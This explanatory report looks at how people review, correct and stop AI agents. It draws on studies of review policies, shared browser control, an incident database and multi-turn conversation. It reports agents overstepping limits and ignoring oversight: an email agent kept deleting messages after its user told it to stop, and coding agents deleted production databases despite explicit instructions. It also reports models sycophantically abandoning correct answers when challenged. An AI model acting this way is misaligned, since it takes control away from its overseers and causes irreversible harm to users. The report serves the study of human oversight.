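A company that receives hundreds of results from an agent may not be able to check them all, so it has to choose which ones a person reviews. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice at Scale AI, a company that tests AI systems. They used a method called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) to find the smallest amount of human review that meets a chosen standard of reliability.

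They used 750 questions about medical records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent searched the record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Under the review policy, the company accepts verdicts above a certain confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. If $c$ is the share it accepts, $a$ the share of those that are right, and $h$ the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the overall reliability is

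$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

The researchers chose each system's confidence threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To allow for chance, they required the lower end of the confidence interval for reliability to reach the 76% target, so the reliability estimates are well above 76%.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without review (first half of cases) | 72.8% | 72.5% |
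| Cases sent to review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Right among accepted cases | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer success rate that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

The two systems were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes, so the answers that the company would accept without review were more often right. (The accepted-case figures follow from the reliability formula.)

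No clinicians reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, and the results depend heavily on this assumption. If reviewers got 75% right, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target under the same policy, but GPT-5.4 would not. Reviewers must also find the right verdict, not just detect a wrong one, and their cases may be harder than average because the agent was unsure about them.

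The reviewers' success rate also limits what review can achieve. The accepted answers were never more than 90% right, so no policy could exceed 90% overall. To reach even 85%, all 16 systems needed reviewers to check more than 90% of their cases.

Comparing systems at a single target can mislead, because many use only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and its only policy that met the target sent every case to a person. Qwen 3.7 Plus had a better confidence signal than MiniMax M3 and the same accuracy in the first half of cases, but it sent 61.9% of cases to review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because its nearest available threshold sent more cases than the target required.

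### Mistakes that redoing can't repair

Zhou and colleagues assume that an error persists until the user corrects it. The 95 failed runs support this. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. An agent or tool flagged something in 31% of the runs, but nothing done in response removed the error. But the sample overstates how persistent errors are, because it leaves out runs in which an agent made a mistake, recovered and succeeded.

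If errors tend to occur early, a question before the work begins may be more useful than any later check. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes an agent that takes 30 actions on a quarterly report before discovering that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. One question at the second step would have avoided all of that work and spared the user from having to notice the wrong quarters in a table that otherwise looks correct.

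The formula's redo term covers only the time needed to repeat the faulty steps, but some actions leave effects that repetition doesn't remove. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Retrying from the step before the mistake would leave the account with the wrong name.

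Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. For these errors, correcting the agent matters more than rerunning the steps, but the formula doesn't account for a good correction making the next attempt more likely to succeed.

Even steps the user has confirmed may not stay correct. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that an approval can expire, so an agent can't always resume safely from the last approved point. A user might confirm a hotel's price and dates, then find an error in a later step. By the time the agent has redone that step, the room may cost more or no longer be available.

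## After the correction: whether the agent follows, resists or gives way

When a user reports an error, the agent may fix it, carry on as before, or accept a correction that is itself wrong. In one small study, people who could take over the browser from an agent completed 95% of their tasks, while the agent alone completed 48%. Typed corrections are less dependable, because early mistakes tend to persist in a long conversation and language models sometimes change correct answers when a user questions them.

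### Sharing a browser

*CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets a user and an agent take turns. Before each action, the extension highlights the button or field the agent has chosen and shows the agent's reason. If the user doesn't object within five seconds, the agent goes ahead. The user can also reject the action, do a few steps by hand and then press a button to let the agent resume. The extension adds the user's steps to the agent's history.

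The researchers tried the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses realistic copies of websites. They used the models GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, both now well out of date.

| Who did the task | Tasks completed | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
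| Llama and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |

With GPT-4o, the user took only 15.2% of the steps. In one task, the agent opened a list of forums but couldn't find the one called "space". The user went to the forum and handed back control, and the agent then found the right post and its comments. Users usually stepped in when the agent kept repeating an invalid action or did something obviously wrong, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order.

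Three of the researchers played the users, so they knew the system well and were watching for mistakes. If each of them did all 27 tasks, the gap between 95% and 89% is about five attempts out of 81. The agent took the final step in only 52% of the tasks, barely more than the 48% it completed alone. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people finishing the work themselves rather than from the agent doing better after a correction.

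### When people step in

In a follow-up, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people using the same extension. Each person did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choice, which gave 400 runs with 2,748 agent steps. People took an average of 1.6 steps in the standard tasks and 0.9 in their own. (These averages imply about 500 human steps altogether, although the researchers give a total of 1,476.)

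Some participants stepped in to correct a wrong click, free the agent from a loop or operate a menu it couldn't handle. Participants also intervened because their own request had been vague. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not realize that the brand mattered until they saw the agent choose one. Such corrections are useful, but they depend on the user watching at that moment.

The researchers sorted the participants into four groups:

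- **Hands-off** users almost never intervened.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often, did many steps themselves and sometimes returned control.
- **Collaborative** users made short, early corrections and consistently returned control.
- **Takeover** users intervened rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.

The four groups aren't strong evidence that users fall into four natural types, because the clustering method produces as many groups as the researchers request and the study had 20 participants, aged 20 to 30. But the groups illustrate that users may take over either to help the agent past an obstacle or because they have given up on it.

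Huq and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user was about to step in, so that an agent could pause at those points. They tested the models on 251 steps, of which about 37 were interventions. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same accuracy as a program that always predicts no intervention. Its published scores are consistent with 16 predicted interventions, eight of them correct, which would mean it missed 29 of the 37. The researchers report gains of 61 to 63 percentage points over the same models before training, which were right on only 18% to 24% of steps.

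Better predictions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the data record when people stepped in, not when they should have. If a user overlooks a wrong price, the training data label that step as needing no intervention. A model that fit these data perfectly would let the agent continue past the errors people usually miss.

Users liked an agent that paused only when a model predicted that they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it an average of 36.8% higher than earlier participants had rated the original version. Only four of them had used both versions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a version, so differences between the two groups could partly explain the higher ratings.

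### Watching a staged mistake

For *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), researchers mostly from Apple recruited 20 people within their company for a Wizard-of-Oz study. Participants thought they were using an agent, but a researcher in another room was operating the mouse and keyboard. This let the researchers repeat the same mistakes with different participants.

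Half the participants booked accommodation on Airbnb and half shopped on Apple's website. In one staged error, the agent couldn't find an option the user wanted, such as a yellow iPad mini, and kept repeating the same steps. In another, it ran smoothly but made a wrong selection, such as incorrect dates for a stay.

Many participants pressed the interrupt button when they saw a problem, and they commonly wanted to then give the agent a new command. One would have told the agent to forget about the color and move on. Others wanted to return to an earlier step without losing all the work. One wanted to tell the agent to "go back up a level", and another wanted a diagram of the agent's choices so they could pick a different branch.

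Several participants pointed out that an interrupt button is useless to someone who isn't watching, and most doubted that they would watch closely in real life. The researchers don't report how many people noticed the wrong dates. The study also can't show whether agents obey corrections, because the "agent" was a person who could understand what the participant meant.

### What 695 incidents have in common

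In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) looked at cases where real agents caused trouble. They searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates and checking the remaining records against news reports, they had 695 incidents.

Two researchers read 200 of the incidents and grouped them by what had gone wrong between the person and the agent. They revised the groups more than 16 times and ended up with 12 types of failure. They then coded 139 incidents independently to test the categories. Their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, depending on the type, where 1 would be perfect. Four of the types concern what happens after an error:

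| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 152 (22%) | 114 | 38 |
| Someone sees the error but has no chance to stop it in time | 60 (9%) | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 (6%) | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly correct the result | 42 (6%) | 22 | 20 |

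An incident can appear in more than one row. Low autonomy means the user took part in each exchange or decision, and high autonomy means the agent led the work. The definition of an agent includes chatbots, Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot, so many of the incidents did not involve operating a browser.

In the 25 low-autonomy cases of failed intervention, the most common pattern was that the agent continued or escalated after the user objected. For example, users of the companion chatbot Replika complained that it kept making sexual advances after they had rejected them. The researchers don't count how many of the 25 cases followed this pattern.

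The high-autonomy failures more often involved a process that was already running. An Australian telecommunications company's bot mistakenly sent technicians to jobs and kept sending them while staff tried to stop it. Sometimes the damage happens too fast for anyone to try. A coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

### An inbox that kept emptying

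A director of alignment at Meta, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, watched her OpenClaw agent start deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop, but it kept going. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer to shut down the program, and by then she had permanently lost more than 200 emails.

She noticed the error as it happened, needed no outside source to confirm it, and knew exactly what she wanted the agent to do. An interface that made errors easier to spot would have made little difference, because the failure came in redirecting the agent.

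A typed command becomes part of the text that the model reads, so it stops the agent only if the model acts on it. Shutting down the program, her other method, works whatever the model does. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found the same weakness in rules that users set beforehand. Replit's coding agent, for instance, deleted a company's database despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. A user who needs a reliable way to stop an agent therefore needs to know in advance how to end the program or withdraw its access to an account.

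Even a successful stop would not have brought back the emails. Agents can't always undo their own work. One agent removed another person from a gym waitlist while testing what it could do. When the user asked it to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

### Why the incidents don't give a failure rate

Failed interventions account for 42 of the 695 incidents, or 6%. The databases can't show how often attempts to stop an agent fail, because nobody reports an incident when the agent stops as told, so the total number of attempts is unknown.

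The 152 undetected errors are also an odd sample, because someone eventually detected them. An academic found invented references in an already published report that the consulting firm Deloitte had written for the Australian government with the help of AI. If nobody had checked the references, the case would not be in a database.

The collection isn't complete even for reported incidents. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had skipped and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents. All 23 fit the existing categories, so the list of failure types is more trustworthy than the share of incidents in each type.

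Comparing the low- and high-autonomy columns is also risky, because the incidents span 2016 to 2026 and most of the high-autonomy cases come from the later years. Differences between the columns may partly reflect newer products or changes in what journalists chose to cover. Still, it makes sense that the cases with no time to intervene are mostly high-autonomy, since those agents do more between human decisions.

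### Early mistakes that stay in the conversation

An agent that accepts a correction may still be influenced by its earlier work. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied a version of this problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using more than 200,000 simulated conversations. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving math problems, split each into pieces, and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message.

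One problem is about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while two melt every 15 minutes. If the model receives the detail about melting last, it may already have calculated that he needs three hours. He loses eight snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. To get this right, the model has to discard an answer it has already given, which is still in the conversation.

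The 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. They often proposed a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on it. Their best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The problem appeared even when the user sent just two messages.

An additional test on four kinds of task shows how much a restart might help:

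| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per message | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per message, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per message, then a full recap | 76.6% | 66.5% |

In both the first and last rows, the model gets one message containing everything it needs, but in the last row that message follows the earlier conversation. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that history, even though it had already had several chances to answer. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect all their requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

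This experiment only partly resembles correcting an agent, because the simulated user kept adding facts but never told the model which part of an earlier answer was wrong. The simulated user was more like the parent in the zoo example who adds "at weekends" after seeing the first result than the parent who points out a misread price. Performance may also drop less on tasks that divide into separate parts. It didn't drop when the researchers had two models translate a document a few sentences at a time.

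### Do newer models still get lost?

Tests from 2026 suggest that models still do worse in longer conversations, though how much worse varies greatly. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. *TurnWise* (2026) also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in longer conversations than on single requests.

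*ToolTurns* (November 2026) tested models that use software tools. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up, and Opus 4.8 then recovered by about three points. Some of the measured drop may not be real, because the automated judge did not have access to evidence the model had collected for earlier requests. The follow-ups were new requests rather than corrections, so the six-point drop doesn't measure how often corrections fail.

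*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that models that search for documents before answering were still less accurate when a question was spread over several messages. Some found the right evidence but failed to use it. However, at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy, and with some search methods, combining the conversation into a single question removed the loss completely.

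Researchers disagree about the cause. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends. If so, a clearer correction should help a great deal. Other work suggests that training can fix the problem, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to information spread across messages as they would to a single complete request, and the models regained 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) had success training models to keep a short, updated memory instead of relying on the full conversation.

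### Giving way to a mistaken user

The opposite problem is an agent that is too easy to correct. Suppose the agent correctly reports that an adult zoo ticket costs $22 at weekends, but the parent remembers paying $17 and tells the agent to change the price. If the agent gives way and also uses the old child price, the day tickets come to $224 and look cheaper than the $230 pass. The parent will probably trust this wrong answer more than the original because they checked it.

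AI researchers call a model's tendency to adopt the user's view sycophancy. Models can show it even when the user offers no alternative. *Not One Belief* (October 2026) cites earlier experiments in which just asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy. In its own results, challenges with no content led models to abandon correct answers, but neither these challenges nor repeating the question got them to correct wrong ones.

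A rough calculation shows why this matters. *Who Flips?* (2026) defines a model's flip rate as the probability that it abandons a correct answer after a counterargument. Let $b$ be the equivalent probability for a vague challenge, and $r$ the probability that such a challenge repairs a wrong answer. If a share $a$ of the agent's answers are right, and the user challenges a share $D$ of the wrong answers and a share $F$ of the right ones, the share of right answers changes by

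$$(1-a)\,D\,r - a\,F\,b$$

If vague challenges never fix a wrong answer ($r = 0$), they can only add errors. For example, if an agent gives 1,000 answers and 80% are right, a user who raises false alarms as often as people did with the old Magentic-UI interface would challenge 67 right answers. If the agent then changes half of those to wrong answers, a proportion chosen only for illustration, the user adds about 33 errors. With an agent that is right 98% of the time, the same rates would add about 41 errors to the original 20.

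When a user disputes an answer, an agent that can reopen the website may do better than a model answering from memory, because it can check the answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) distinguishes models that stand by their answer after a challenge from those that yield to the user and those that refer to an outside expert or source. If the dispute is about a ticket price, the most useful response is to go back to the zoo's price list, because that can correct the mistake whether the agent or the user made it.

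An agent should therefore defer to the user in some situations but not others. If a user says "stop", the agent should usually stop at once, because an unnecessary pause seldom does much harm. If a user states a fact, the agent should check it when it can. An agent would fail in both ways if it questioned a command to stop deleting emails but accepted any price the user mentioned.

### Four ways to redirect an agent

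A user who has found an error can say what is wrong, suggest a better source, take over, or restart with a new instruction. None of the experiments above compared all four methods on the same errors. The table is therefore an inference from how agents work, and separate measurements support it for only some of the methods.

| Method | What the user has to do | What may remain wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
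| Name the fault | Find the wrong step and describe it | The underlying cause, and conclusions the agent drew from the error |
| Name a better source | Know where the right information is | Mistakes in reading the new source, and other facts from the old one |
| Take over | Be present and able to do the step | Earlier errors, and the agent's tendency to make the same mistake later |
| Restart with a new instruction | Know and state every requirement | Actions already taken, and errors the agent makes on every attempt |

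**Naming the fault** has some experimental support. In the OSWorld test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, agents gained more from a retry when a simulated user told them what had gone wrong. In the zoo example, this method suits the misclick. The parent can tell the agent that it read the "Family Plus" price and should read the row for the ordinary family pass. A complaint that the total "looks wrong" is easier for the parent to make but may lead the agent to change something that was right.

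**Naming a better source** suits cases where the agent has relied on an outdated travel blog. The parent can ask the agent to take every price from the zoo's own website, much as one user told an agent that it should have searched Google. The parent can do this without knowing the right price, as long as they know who sets it. This should also protect against the parent's own mistakes, because the agent looks up the price instead of relying on the parent's memory. This is an inference, though, and the agent could still misread the zoo's page.

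**Taking over** is the best choice when the user can do something that the agent can't. If the child price never loads, the parent might open the booking page, select a child ticket and hand back control. The CowPilot results support this method, but the users in that study were experts and often finished the tasks themselves. Supplying one price also doesn't stop the agent from inventing another when a different page fails to load. A user with dozens of similar items to correct would have to keep taking over or explain the fault to the agent as well.

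Restarting in a new conversation suits an instruction that was incomplete from the start. The parent could ask for the cost of four weekend visits for two adults and two children, using prices from the zoo's website. Laban and colleagues' results favor this over adding "at weekends" to a long conversation, but those results come from text tasks with older models. The agent also has to repeat steps it got right. A parent who hasn't noticed that the prices were for a Tuesday will probably leave out the weekend again.

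If the agent has been changing files or accounts, the user needs to make sure the old run has ended, then check what it changed, before giving a new instruction. Otherwise the new run may start from a half-emptied inbox, or reorder something the first run already bought.
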